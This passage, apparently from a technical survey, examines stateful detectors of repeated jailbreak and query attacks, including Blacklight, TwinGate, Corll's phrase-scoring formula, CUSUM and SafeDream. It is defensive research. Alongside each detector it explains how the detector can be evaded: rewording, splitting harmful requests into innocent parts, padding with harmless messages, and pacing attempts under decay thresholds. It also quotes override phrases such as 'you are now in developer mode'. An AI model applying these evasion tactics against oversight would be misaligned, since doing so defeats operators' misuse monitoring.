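The first arrangement suits a threshold of about 0.5, and the second suits a stricter one. With longer bands, the system checks fewer irrelevant prompts but misses more real near-duplicates. Leskovec names such misses as the main drawback of searching by hash. At a similarity of 0.5, the first arrangement misses 13% of pairs. These misses matter less when an attacker has already made several attempts, because the system only has to match the new prompt to one of them. If the misses were independent, three earlier attempts at a similarity of 0.5 would all escape retrieval about 0.2% of the time.

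### Blacklight

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) at the University of Chicago applied set overlap to attacks on image classifiers. In these attacks, the attacker tries to make an image that looks unchanged to people but gets the wrong label. The attacker changes the pixels slightly, checks the classifier's answer and adjusts them again, often thousands of times. The researchers reasoned that this process must produce many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely send.

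Blacklight first rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, so that tiny changes disappear. It then writes the image out as one long row of numbers and cuts the row into overlapping segments, which play the role of n-grams. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels yields 3,053 segments of 20 numbers each. Blacklight hashes every segment and keeps the first 50 hashes in numerical order, which is essentially Broder's 1997 method. It flags the new image if more than 25 of these hashes match those of a single earlier image. Li and colleagues also mixed a secret random value into the hashes so that attackers could not calculate which segments Blacklight would keep.

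In the 2022 version of their paper, Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image-recognition tasks. Blacklight detected every attack. It needed an average of two to eight queries to detect seven of them. The eighth took 18 to 42 because it begins with an unrelated image and approaches its target gradually. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the 2020 tests, attackers who kept going after each detection succeeded in 78% to 100% of runs against the account-based detector of Chen and colleagues.

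Searching by hash also kept Blacklight fast. With a million earlier queries in the database, it checked a small image in 4 to 8 milliseconds. The detector of Chen and colleagues took 12 seconds to search a single history of the same size.

Blacklight's false positive rate per query was below 0.1% on the standard test images. It rose to 0.37% on photographs of the same kinds of object and 1.74% on video frames, even after Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates. A common method for finding altered copies of images flagged 67% of the video frames; Blacklight did better because it flags only much closer matches. Blacklight also rejects the query without closing the account, so each mistake does less harm to a legitimate user.

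Attackers could evade detection by making larger changes. When Li and colleagues allowed four times the usual distortion, Blacklight detected only 40% of runs for two of the five attacks they tested. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised detection to 95% for one of these attacks but did not help with the other, and it increased the false positive rate to 0.74%. Li and colleagues still considered Blacklight robust against attackers who knew how it worked. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later disputed the security of this class of defences.

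In a text experiment in the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues used Blacklight to protect a program that classified film reviews, and tested three attacks that change a review slightly until it gets the wrong label. Blacklight detected all of them by the second query, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. This doesn't show that the same method would stop jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker can discard every word of a failed prompt and start again, while someone who wants a particular review misclassified has to keep most of its wording for it to remain the same review.

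### Wording and meaning

Set overlap measures the wording of prompts, not their meaning. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash and n-gram overlap to remove duplicates from a collection of 3.62 million prompts, but not to detect attacks. The attacks in the paper split a forbidden request into innocent-sounding questions that are sent separately and have little in common, even in meaning. One example divides a question about burning down a house for the insurance money into three questions about wiring and electrical fires.

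The student can defeat set overlap with much less effort by typing "Show me what a finished exercise four should look like", as in the earlier example. This prompt shares no word trigrams with the forbidden request, "Please give me the full solution to exercise four now", and the similarity is 0.18 for both single words and character trigrams. The legitimate request for a first hint scored higher on all three measures, with 0.23 for word trigrams, 0.54 for single words and 0.51 for character trigrams.

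## Similarity when the wording changes

To recognise "Show me what a finished exercise four should look like" as another request for the solution, the tutor has to compare the prompts' embeddings instead of their words. A neural network called an encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, which is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A well-trained encoder places the two requests close together.

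There are two common ways to measure closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, so it is 0 for identical embeddings. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If every embedding has length 1, both measures rank pairs in the same order, because

distance² = 2 - 2 × cosine similarity.

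A cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, corresponds to a distance of 0.45.

### Nearest-neighbour detection

Comparing pixels fails for images much as comparing words fails for prompts. Rotating a photograph of a dog slightly changes most of the pixel values, but the picture still shows the same dog. Chen and colleagues therefore trained an encoder for their 2019 detector to ignore such changes.

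The encoder was trained on pairs of images. Half of the pairs contained an image and an altered copy, which might be shifted, rotated, cropped or brighter than the original. The other half contained two different images. Training reduced a contrastive loss, a number that measures how badly the encoder handles these pairs. For an image and its altered copy, the loss is the squared distance between their embeddings, so training pulls them together. For two different images, there is a loss only if their embeddings are closer than a set distance, called the margin, so training pushes them apart only until they reach it.

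The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Chen and colleagues started with a small network that could already label these photographs, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs the 256 numbers of the embedding. The finished detector handles each new query in three steps:

1. Encode the image and find the k closest embeddings in the same user's history.
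2. Calculate the average of those k distances.
3. Flag the query if the average is below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived as queries in random order. This is a false positive rate per query, and they noted that a real service might need a lower one. The rate also applies to a user who sends unrelated photographs, so someone who sends 60 pictures of the same dog would probably trigger the detector more often.

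The detector compares each query with its k nearest neighbours, with k set to 50. An ordinary image may have one or two close neighbours by chance but rarely has 50, so a larger k allows a looser threshold at the same false positive rate. The benefit levelled off at about 50. With this setting, the detector cannot flag anything until it has seen 50 earlier queries.

A chatbot would need a much smaller k. Suppose the tutor compares a student's new request with five earlier prompts. Two are refused requests for the solution, at distances of 0.3 and 0.4, and three are ordinary questions, at distances of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With k = 2, the average distance is 0.35. With k = 5, the ordinary questions raise it to 0.86. If the system flags averages below 0.5, it would flag the request only with k = 2.

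Chen and colleagues counted how often each attack triggered the detector before succeeding. They repeated some tests with a simpler detector that compared pixels directly.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Detections with the encoder | Detections with pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | – |
| Boundary attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | – |
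| NES, images lightly disguised | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| NES, images heavily disguised | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| NES, images disguised by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |

NES and the boundary attack are the two standard attacks mentioned earlier. The encoder made no difference when the attacker disguised the images lightly. In the last two tests, however, it produced about eight times as many detections, so the attacker would have needed about eight times as many accounts.

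The detector works only against attackers who have to stay close to a particular image. The classifier it protected was 92% accurate, so an attacker who wanted any mistake could expect to find one after about 13 unrelated images. Jailbreakers fall between these two kinds of attacker, because they usually want one particular answer but will accept any prompt that produces it.

Later encoders need far fewer queries to detect an attack. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted CLIP, a large encoder already trained on images and text, using training pairs that included images altered to confuse it. AdvQDet flags a query if it closely matches even one earlier query from any user, and it detected seven kinds of attack more than 99% of the time within five queries. Instead of refusing a flagged query, it can also return the stored answer to the earlier one, so that the attacker learns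 nothing new.

### Why every threshold has a cost

Even with a better encoder, the operator still has to choose a threshold. Suppose the first student's reworded requests are spread evenly between distances of 0.2 and 0.8 from the original refused request, while other students' honest questions about exercise four lie between 0.5 and 1.2. The ranges overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely.

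| Flag prompts closer than | Reworded requests caught | Honest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 43% |

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived a mathematical limit on how well any such detector can perform. They considered an attacker who adds random noise to an image and a detector that flags two images if their embeddings are within a distance t. Let M be the average distance between two unrelated images before encoding, and let f be the share of unrelated pairs that the detector wrongly matches. The encoder scales every distance by a factor between a and b.

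The argument has two steps. After encoding, unrelated images are at most bM apart on average. A share 1 - f of these pairs are more than t apart, so the average is also at least t(1 - f). The threshold t therefore cannot exceed bM / (1 - f). Next, noise of size s moves the embedding by at least a × s, so the detector can only catch the altered image if a × s is no greater than t. Together, these steps mean that it can only catch noise of size

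s ≤ (b / a) × M / (1 - f).

The detection rate cannot exceed the share of the attacker's changes that are within this limit. The limit is higher if legitimate images differ more from one another, or if the encoder stretches some differences much more than others. Contrastive training is meant to produce this uneven stretching by shrinking the distance between an image and its altered copy while keeping different images apart.

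The formula provides limited information about practical detectors. Since b is at least as large as a, the limit is never smaller than M, so the formula rules out detection only when the attacker's changes are larger than the average distance between unrelated images. Accepting more false positives barely raises the limit, which increases by less than 1% when f rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Hooda and colleagues provide better evidence of a trade-off. They tested Blacklight and PIHA, a detector that gives each image a short code designed to change little when the image does. They drew a million images from each of two large collections to estimate false positives, and measured detection on noisy versions of 100 images. With both detectors, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more legitimate ones. More noise made the trade-off worse for the defender.

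Noise also hindered the attacker, because the classifier's outputs for very noisy images were less useful for deciding what to change next. Something similar may be true of prompts. A student who rewrites the whole request is harder to match with earlier attempts, but learns less from another refusal than one who changes a single word and sees whether that word caused the refusal. Learning less from each refusal won't hold the student back much if they can succeed by luck.

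Wang and colleagues report that attackers who know how these defences work have evaded the similarity thresholds of several published detectors, including Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues.

### Scoring a group of queries

One response is to judge a whole group of related queries instead of the closest pair. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents QPA, an image detector that links each new query to the most similar earlier one. Over time, the links form separate groups. QPA scores each group by adding up the similarities of its links, much as AdvGuard scores groups of prompts.

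Adding similarity scores works better than averaging them against a cautious attacker. Suppose an attacker sends 40 queries, and each one after the first has a similarity of only 0.3 to the closest earlier query. The group has 39 links and a total score of 11.7. A legitimate user who sends two nearly identical photographs creates one link with a similarity of 0.9. The attacker's total is 13 times the legitimate user's, even though the attacker's average similarity is only a third as high.

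Adding up links also means that many weak, accidental ones could make harmless queries look suspicious. To avoid this, QPA first measures how similar about 1,000 ordinary queries are to one another, then links two queries only if their similarity is higher than 90% of those values. Like AdvGuard, it uses Grubbs' test to pick out groups with unusually high totals.

A second neural network then examines how the queries in each suspicious group are linked. An attacker typically tries several variations of one image, moves to a slightly better image and varies that one too. The links between these queries form a series of connected clusters, while accidental links between harmless queries form no regular pattern.

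Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA with six attacks and four image collections. On average, its false positive rate per query was 0.04%, compared with 0.17% for PIHA, and its precision was 98%, compared with 81%. Attackers using a method designed to evade similarity detectors succeeded in about 4% of attempts against QPA, 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

But QPA needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, while Blacklight and PIHA needed about five when they detected one. The 15 extra queries matter little on an image classifier, where attacks often take hundreds or thousands of queries, but they could matter a great deal on a chatbot. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 5% within five attempts to 18% within 20.

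QPA also deletes its groups every 24 hours to limit memory use, so it can't link a slow attack's new prompts to those from before the deletion. The tutor could keep the groups for longer because a single student sends few prompts.

### Using the system's answers

Large groups of similar queries can also be harmless, as with the security camera stills mentioned earlier. The two-stage detector from Lee and colleagues handles such cases by checking whether successive queries depend on earlier answers.

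Its first stage collects similar queries into sequences. When a sequence reaches 15 queries, the second stage analyzes the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the first image. An attacker trying to change that label keeps the alterations that reduce the confidence and discards the others, so the confidence values tend to follow a trend. The values for images from a camera with a fixed view should vary at random.

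The Ljung-Box statistical test checks whether the values in a sequence are correlated with earlier values. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much correlation if the values were unrelated. Lee and colleagues flagged sequences with a p-value below 0.025. In the tests they used to choose this cutoff, it caught every attack sequence of 15 queries and flagged 2% of the harmless sequences.

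They then tested the detector on 300 other harmless sequences of 50 images each. A third of the sequences contained unrelated images, a third one image with different random noise each time, and a third successive camera stills. The detector flagged none of them, while Blacklight flagged all the sequences of highly similar images. The detector needed an average of 20 queries to identify attacks on small images and 45 for attacks on larger ones.

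A car driving slowly towards a camera can also produce a trend, because the classifier's confidence that the image contains a car may rise from frame to frame. The tests used stills from only a few camera feeds, so they don't show how often this would happen.

The tutor would need a different measure, since a chatbot's reply doesn't come with a confidence value for a fixed label. One option is the score that a per-prompt filter often gives each prompt for how likely it is to break the rules. If the first student learns from each refusal, the scores might fall from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The second student, who doesn't understand the exercise, might stay near 0.1 however often they reword the question. Lee and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unknown whether scores for real prompts follow this pattern.

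### Requests that share a goal but little wording

General-purpose text encoders group prompts largely by apparent topic. This helps detect simple rewording, because two requests for the same solution share both a topic and a purpose. But a request for a hint on the same problem also shares the topic, so the encoder might place it almost as close to a request for the solution.

The tutor's operator could reduce this problem with the kind of contrastive training that Chen and colleagues used for images. Each matching pair would be two different ways of asking for the finished solution, while each non-matching pair would combine a request for the solution with a request for a hint about the same exercise. The encoder would then learn to give more weight to the difference between a hint and a solution.

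Similarity is harder to measure when someone splits a forbidden request into innocent-sounding parts, a method called a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a way to generate tests for such attacks and for defences against them. It found that decomposition was an effective way to misuse models and identified stateful defences as a countermeasure. These defences use the history of requests, but they still need a way to recognise which requests belong together.

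Splitting a task is not suspicious in itself. Suppose a student has to write a program for exercise 4 that finds the most common words in a file. The student might ask how to read a file, how to count words and how to sort a list. Together, the answers come close to a complete solution, but a tutor should encourage this way of working. A detector for decomposition attacks therefore has to recognise harmful goals, not just sets of questions that fit together.

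### How TwinGate links the parts

Sun and colleagues designed TwinGate to find the parts of a harmful request in traffic from all users. It uses two encoders. One learns to place parts of the same harmful goal close together. The other is a frozen encoder, an existing model used without further training, and is meant to prevent false alarms.

Training the first encoder required many examples of split requests. Sun and colleagues took 8,681 harmful goals from public safety tests and had three language models split each one into innocent-looking questions. They kept a set only if each question appeared safe by itself and the combined answers were harmful and usable. The same three models also split 250,625 harmless goals. If they had written only the harmful questions, the encoder might have learned to recognise their writing style instead of the harmful goals. Another 603,842 unsplit harmless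 requests provided background traffic and brought the collection to 3.62 million.

During training, the encoder receives a mixture of harmful parts and harmless requests. Its loss is smallest when each harmful part is much closer to the other parts of the same goal than to everything else in the mixture. If a harmful part has just one partner in the mixture, the loss is

-log( e^(s/T) / (e^(s/T) + e^(u1/T) + e^(u2/T) + ...) ).

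Here s is the cosine similarity to the partner, and u1, u2 and so on are the similarities to the other requests. T controls how strongly the highest similarities dominate the result.

Suppose T is 0.5 and there are two other requests. Before training, a harmful part has a similarity of 0.2 to its partner and 0.4 and 0.1 to the others, so the loss is 1.20. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the others to -0.1 and -0.2, the loss falls to 0.22.

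TwinGate calculates this loss only for the harmful parts. Training pushes them away from harmless requests, but never pulls harmless requests towards one another. Harmless requests need to stay spread out because TwinGate treats closeness as a warning sign. When Sun and colleagues also trained the encoder to group harmless requests, its performance collapsed.

Each training group also includes the original harmful request. In the earlier example about an insurance fire, a question about circuit overloads may have little in common with one about the properties of cables. But both are related to the full request, so pulling each towards it also brings them closer to each other. The encoder performed substantially worse when trained without the full requests. Sun and colleagues left these requests out of the test traffic because a real attacker would avoid sending them.

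When a new request arrives, TwinGate takes four steps:

1. Both encoders compute an embedding of the request.
2. TwinGate compares the frozen encoder's embedding with those of all earlier requests. If one is almost identical, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision and skips the next step.
3. Otherwise, it compares the trained encoder's embedding with those of all earlier requests and blocks the new request if any of them is close enough.
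4. It stores both embeddings and the decision.

In the insurance example, the question about circuit overloads passes because nothing similar has arrived before. Thousands of unrelated requests may follow. If the question about old wiring then arrives from a different account, the frozen encoder finds no near-duplicate, but the trained encoder should place it close to the first question, and TwinGate then blocks it.

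If 200 students ask about the same exercise before a deadline, the trained encoder would give their questions nearly identical embeddings, and step 3 alone would block everyone after the first student. Step 2 prevents these false alarms by identifying the later questions as repeats of one TwinGate has already allowed.

The same rule makes TwinGate unsuitable as the only defence against repeated attempts. Once it allows a request, it will also allow any number of near-duplicates. An operator would still need to count near-duplicates separately, for example with the set-overlap methods used for small edits.

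### What TwinGate caught

In tests on goals that the encoder had not seen in training, TwinGate's recall was above 0.76, with a false positive rate below 0.002 per request. Recall here is the share of harmful goals for which TwinGate blocked at least one part, so a goal counts even if the attacker received useful answers to other parts before the block.

Some delay is unavoidable because the first part of an attack has no earlier part to match. Sun and colleagues also tested stricter rules that required matches with two or three earlier requests.

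| Earlier matches required | Recall per goal | Average position of the first blocked part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 4.11 |

In the attacks that TwinGate caught with one match required, the attacker received answers to an average of 1.65 parts before the first block. If the information essential to the attacker's goal is in the last part, blocking that part may be enough, but if it is in the first part, the block comes too late.

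A false positive rate of 0.002, though low for a research test, is high for a large service. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, some of which together make up 100 attacks. At these rates, TwinGate would catch about 76 attacks and wrongly block about 2,000 legitimate requests. If it blocked one request in each attack it caught, its precision, the share of blocked requests that belonged to attacks, would be about 4%.

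Sun and colleagues also tested two filters that classify each request on its own, and both had much lower recall than TwinGate at the same false positive rate. A third system, Window Monitor, checks a fixed number of recent requests. Its recall was fairly competitive, but it flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Window Monitor, because its underlying method was designed to follow one user's session and this test mixed requests from many users.

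Further tests indicate that the special training was necessary. When Sun and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a larger general-purpose one, the results were far worse. Removing the frozen encoder also made the results significantly worse, even though the test data contained no duplicates. Ordinary traffic contains many duplicates, so the decline would probably be greater in practice.

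TwinGate is fast enough for a busy service. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.3 seconds. Memory is a tighter limit, because one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could store embeddings for about six million requests. At 1,700 requests a second, that memory would fill up in about an hour.

To make the history last longer, TwinGate can merge similar old embeddings into one. Sun and colleagues tested this with the parts of each attack spread as far apart as possible. Detection remained strong when the database could hold only a quarter of the requests, but declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. By that measure, the six-million-request database would cover about four hours of traffic at full speed. An attacker who sends one part a day could easily outlast it, unless the operator used much more hardware.

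### Limits of the test data

Three language models wrote all the attacks in TwinGate's main tests, and two of those models belong to the same family, Alibaba's Qwen3. People may divide their requests differently, for example by asking follow-up questions or mixing in details from their own situation. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by removing one model's examples from the training data and testing TwinGate on attacks from that model. Performance fell only slightly. However, the excluded model was one of the two Qwen3 models, and the other remained in the training data, so the test provides little evidence about attacks written by people.

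The harmless requests were also easier to handle than real traffic. They came from public collections of instructions and conversations, and Sun and colleagues removed anything that a safety filter considered suspicious. This makes sense for training, but it probably excluded many of the legitimate requests most likely to cause false alarms. For example, a fire investigator may ask about circuit overloads, old wiring and the heat resistance of cables in a single afternoon. The reported false positive rate doesn't measure how often TwinGate would block people who do this kind of work.

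Because TwinGate ignores which account sent each request, it may also link requests from unrelated users. If an electrician asks about old wiring an hour after someone else asked about circuit overloads, TwinGate could block the electrician's question.

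## Adding up evidence over a sliding window

A single match can have an innocent explanation, as with the electrician's question about wiring, so a tracking system should usually wait for several suspicious prompts before it restricts anyone. The operator has to decide how much each prompt counts and for how long. The simplest rules count blocked prompts (those the model or a per-prompt filter refuses) and act when the count reaches a limit.

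### Counting blocked prompts

A consecutive-block counter adds one for each blocked prompt and returns to zero whenever a prompt gets through. With a limit of three, it stops a student who sends three forbidden requests in a row. The student can avoid reaching the limit by asking a harmless question after every second attempt.

A fixed window divides the day into periods, such as 10:00 to 10:10 and 10:10 to 10:20, and starts a new count in each. This method can miss a burst of requests that crosses from one period into the next. If the limit is three per period, a student can send forbidden requests at 10:08, 10:09, 10:11 and 10:12 without reaching it.

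A sliding window has no such boundary because it always looks back from the latest prompt. Like a stored history, it can cover a number of prompts, such as the last 10, or a length of time, such as the last 10 minutes. The student can fill a 10-prompt window with harmless questions. In a 10-minute window, a blocked prompt stops counting completely as soon as it is 10 minutes old.

With an exponentially decaying score, old evidence fades gradually instead. Each blocked prompt adds one point, and the total halves over a fixed period called the half-life. If a blocked prompt arrives m minutes after the previous one, then

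new score = 1 + old score × 2^(-m / half-life).

The system only has to store the latest score and its time, while a time-based sliding window requires storing the time of every recent blocked prompt.

Suppose a student sends a forbidden request every six minutes and the tutor blocks each one. With a half-life of 10 minutes, 66% of the score remains after six minutes.

| Minute | Blocked prompts in the last 10 minutes | Decaying score |
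|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.66 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 18 | 2 | 2.38 |
| 24 | 2 | 2.57 |

A limit of three attempts in 10 minutes never stops this student, but a decaying score with a threshold of 2.5 stops them on the fifth attempt. The next table shows when each of the five rules would act, first if the student sends only forbidden requests and then if they ask four harmless questions between attempts.

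| Rule | Forbidden requests only | Four harmless questions between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocked in a row | Minute 12 | Never |
| Three blocked in a fixed 10-minute period | Never | Never |
| Three blocked in the last 10 prompts | Minute 12 | Never |
| Three blocked in the last 10 minutes | Never | Never |
| Decaying score above 2.5 | Minute 24 | Minute 24 |

Slow, steady probing can also evade the decaying score. With attempts every six minutes, the score levels off at 2.94, so a threshold of 3 would never stop the student. With a threshold of 2.5, anyone who waits at least 7.4 minutes between attempts can continue indefinitely. That allows about eight attempts an hour, compared with almost 12 under the limit of three in 10 minutes.

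A sliding window can catch fast attempts sooner than a decaying score. Three blocked prompts at four-minute intervals reach the window's limit of three in 10 minutes, but they raise the decaying score to only 2.33, so the student gets a fourth attempt under that rule. An operator can run both rules and act when either one triggers.

### What a longer memory costs legitimate users

A longer window catches slower attackers, but it also gives unrelated mistakes more time to add up. Suppose the tutor's filter wrongly blocks a legitimate student about once an hour, at random times. The table gives the chance that this student is over the limit at any given moment, and how many attempts an attacker can make per hour without reaching it.

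| Limit | Legitimate student over the limit | Attempts per hour open to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Three in 10 minutes | 0.07% | 12 |
| Three in an hour | 8% | 2 |
| Six in an hour | 0.06% | 5 |

Making the window six times as long without changing the limit increases the chance of a false alarm more than 100-fold. Doubling the limit brings false alarms back down and still leaves the attacker fewer than half as many attempts overall. However, the system responds more slowly to a burst, since an attacker can now make five attempts within a minute instead of two.

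Wrongly blocked prompts probably come in clusters, which makes these figures optimistic. A student who asks about a topic the filter handles badly will ask several questions, and the filter may block most of them.

A long memory also slows recovery from a false alarm. A score of 2.5 takes about 46 minutes to fall below 0.1 with a half-life of 10 minutes, but more than four and a half days with a half-life of a day. In the second case, a student who reached 2.5 on Monday evening would still have 1.25 points on Tuesday evening, so two wrongly blocked prompts would be enough to pass the threshold again, instead of the usual three.

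### Why averaging fails

Many detectors give each message a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Corll proves that averaging these scores, though a natural way to combine them, cannot detect persistence.

Corll's example is a weighted average in which recent messages count more, with weights rising evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last. If four messages each score 0.5, the weights are 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2, which add up to 6. The weighted scores add up to 3, so the average is 3/6, or 0.5. With 20 such messages, the average is 15/30, which is still 0.5. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would not flag this conversation, however many more messages scored 0.5.

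The same is true of any average, since an average cannot exceed the highest score in it. When Corll applied the weighted average to nine hand-written attacks, five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 even though every user message contained a suspicious phrase.

Averaging can also weaken detectors that learn from examples. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the security company Zscaler. One network computes an embedding of each message, and a second examines how the messages relate, for example whether the user returns to a topic the model refused earlier. Detection became significantly worse when Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a plain average of the embeddings.

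The full detector had 92.1% recall and 95.9% precision on 14,038 conversations. Its sliding window keeps only the latest 24 messages, including the model's replies, so an attacker can push earlier attempts out with 12 harmless exchanges.

### Corll's formula

Corll's alternative starts with the score of the most suspicious message and raises it when other messages are suspicious too. The software searches each user message for phrases in four categories.

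| Category | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role confusion | 0.5 | "you are now in developer mode" |
| Instruction seeding | 0.4 | "remember this for later" |
| Deferred authority | 0.3 | "admin said it was ok" |
| Escalation probing | 0.3 | "what if you pretend" |

A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The conversation's score is then

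peak + 0.45 × match ratio + diversity + escalation bonus + resampling bonus,

again with a maximum of 1. The software blocks the request if the result is at least 0.7. The terms are:

- **Peak:** the highest score of any single message.
- **Match ratio:** the share of user messages that match at least one category. Corll calls its multiplier, 0.45, the persistence factor.
- **Diversity:** 0.15 for each category after the first that appears anywhere in the conversation.
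- **Escalation bonus:** 0.2 if the scores rise with every message over at least the last three.
- **Resampling bonus:** 0.7 for a run of near-duplicate messages, under the trigram rule described earlier.

Corll works through three conversations of four messages, none of which earns either bonus:

| Message scores | Peak | 0.45 × match ratio | Diversity | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
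| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.4125 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.875 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | Block |

The last conversation is the one that a weighted average would leave at 0.5.

However, the match ratio is itself an average, so harmless messages still dilute it. Suppose a student sends two harmless messages before each one that says "you are now in developer mode". The match ratio never exceeds one third, so the score never exceeds 0.65, and the student can continue all evening. Because the formula measures the proportion of suspicious messages rather than their number, it also gives the same score, 0.95, for two role-confusion messages out of two as for 20 out of 20.

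The formula also doesn't include time. A suspicious phrase counts towards the peak for the rest of the conversation, even if the user returns a week later, but it stops counting as soon as the user opens a new chat.

### How well the formula worked

Corll's test on 10,654 conversations produced the 90.8% recall and 1.20% false positive rate given earlier. The false positive rate is more convincing than the recall because 10,000 of the legitimate conversations were real ChatGPT exchanges from WildChat, a public collection. All 121 false alarms came from these exchanges, and they included role play, creative writing about authority figures, and discussions of what AI systems can do.

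The attacks were much less realistic. Of the 579 that Corll assembled from jailbreak phrases, 179 used phrases from one category, 300 combined several categories, and 100 began with harmless messages before escalating. The formula missed 54 attacks. In 39 of them, the only matches were in a category with a weight of 0.3, and some messages had no matches. In the other 15, harmless opening messages lowered the match ratio.

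When Corll raised the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Recall jumped because an attack in which every message matches one category with a weight of 0.3 scores 0.3 plus the persistence factor. That score is 0.675 at the lower setting and exactly 0.7 at the higher one, so all such attacks reached the threshold at once. Real attackers are unlikely to put a listed phrase in every message, so a service would probably see a smaller and more gradual improvement.

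Corll reports choosing the persistence factor on data separate from the final test data. But the published results for the two stages have the same numbers of attacks and legitimate conversations, and the same recall and false positive rate at 0.45. If the data overlapped, the reported performance may be slightly inflated.

Recall was zero on two collections of innocent-sounding attacks. One of them contained gradual attacks, in which each request goes only a little further than the last. Adding up scores cannot help when every message scores zero, so detecting these attacks requires a better measure of risk.

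### CUSUM

Gradual attacks also require a way to add up small increases in risk. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring a continuous process. After each turn t, it updates a running total G:

G_t = max(0, G_(t-1) + evidence - baseline)

The baseline is the amount of evidence that an ordinary turn produces. Turns above the baseline raise the total and turns below it lower the total, but never below zero. Without that floor, an attacker could ask 50 very harmless questions first to offset later probing.

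The evidence is often a risk estimate r converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of r / (1 - r). Suppose ordinary turns have a risk of 0.1, which gives a baseline of -2.20. A turn with a risk of 0.3 has log-odds of -0.85, which is 1.35 above the baseline, so it adds 1.35 to the total. Four such turns bring the total to 1.35, 2.70, 4.05 and 5.40. A threshold of 5 therefore catches the attack on the fourth turn, while a filter that blocks only single turns with a risk above 0.5 would allow all four.

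Harmless turns lower the total. A turn with a risk of 0.05 subtracts 0.75, so an attacker who sends one after every suspicious turn reaches the threshold only on the 15th turn. If the attacker sends two after each suspicious turn, the total never exceeds 1.35. Waiting between turns doesn't change the total, because the formula counts turns, not minutes. An operator who wanted old evidence to expire would have to add decay over time.

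Raising the baseline pulls legitimate users' totals back towards zero but delays detection. If the baseline is exactly the average for ordinary turns, a legitimate user's total still rises and falls by chance, and the floor at zero limits how far it can fall. For example, if each ordinary turn is equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total reaches 5 after 30 turns on average. But if the operator in the earlier example moved the baseline halfway towards the attack's log-odds, each suspicious turn would add only 0.67, and the alarm would come on the eighth turn instead of the fourth.

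### SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect gradual jailbreaks before the model gives a harmful answer. It sets the baseline at the average for legitimate conversations. The paper justifies this choice of method with a proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the probabilities for ordinary and suspicious behaviour are known, and a conversation satisfies neither condition exactly.

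Before the chatbot's model, Qwen2.5-7B, replies, SafeDream reads the numbers in one of the model's internal layers and uses a small network to convert them into a risk score. The score can reveal a dangerous direction even if the user's words contain no suspicious phrase.

If the CUSUM total is close to the threshold but still below it, SafeDream simulates eight random continuations made of attack messages and eight made of harmless ones, and predicts the total three turns ahead for each. The two groups' totals should differ widely if the conversation is vulnerable, so SafeDream raises the alarm immediately when they do.

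The results include AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate conversation. An AUROC of 1 means every attack scores higher than every legitimate conversation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well a detector ranks conversations but not how many it would block.

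| Test collection | Recall | False positive rate per conversation | AUROC | Average warning before harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 0.908 | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 0.912 | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 0.915 | 1.06 turns |

Corll's formula detected none of the gradual attacks in SafeMTData. On XGuard-Train, five classifiers that evaluated each turn separately had false positive rates of 15% to 22%, and on average they flagged attacks only after the first harmful answer.

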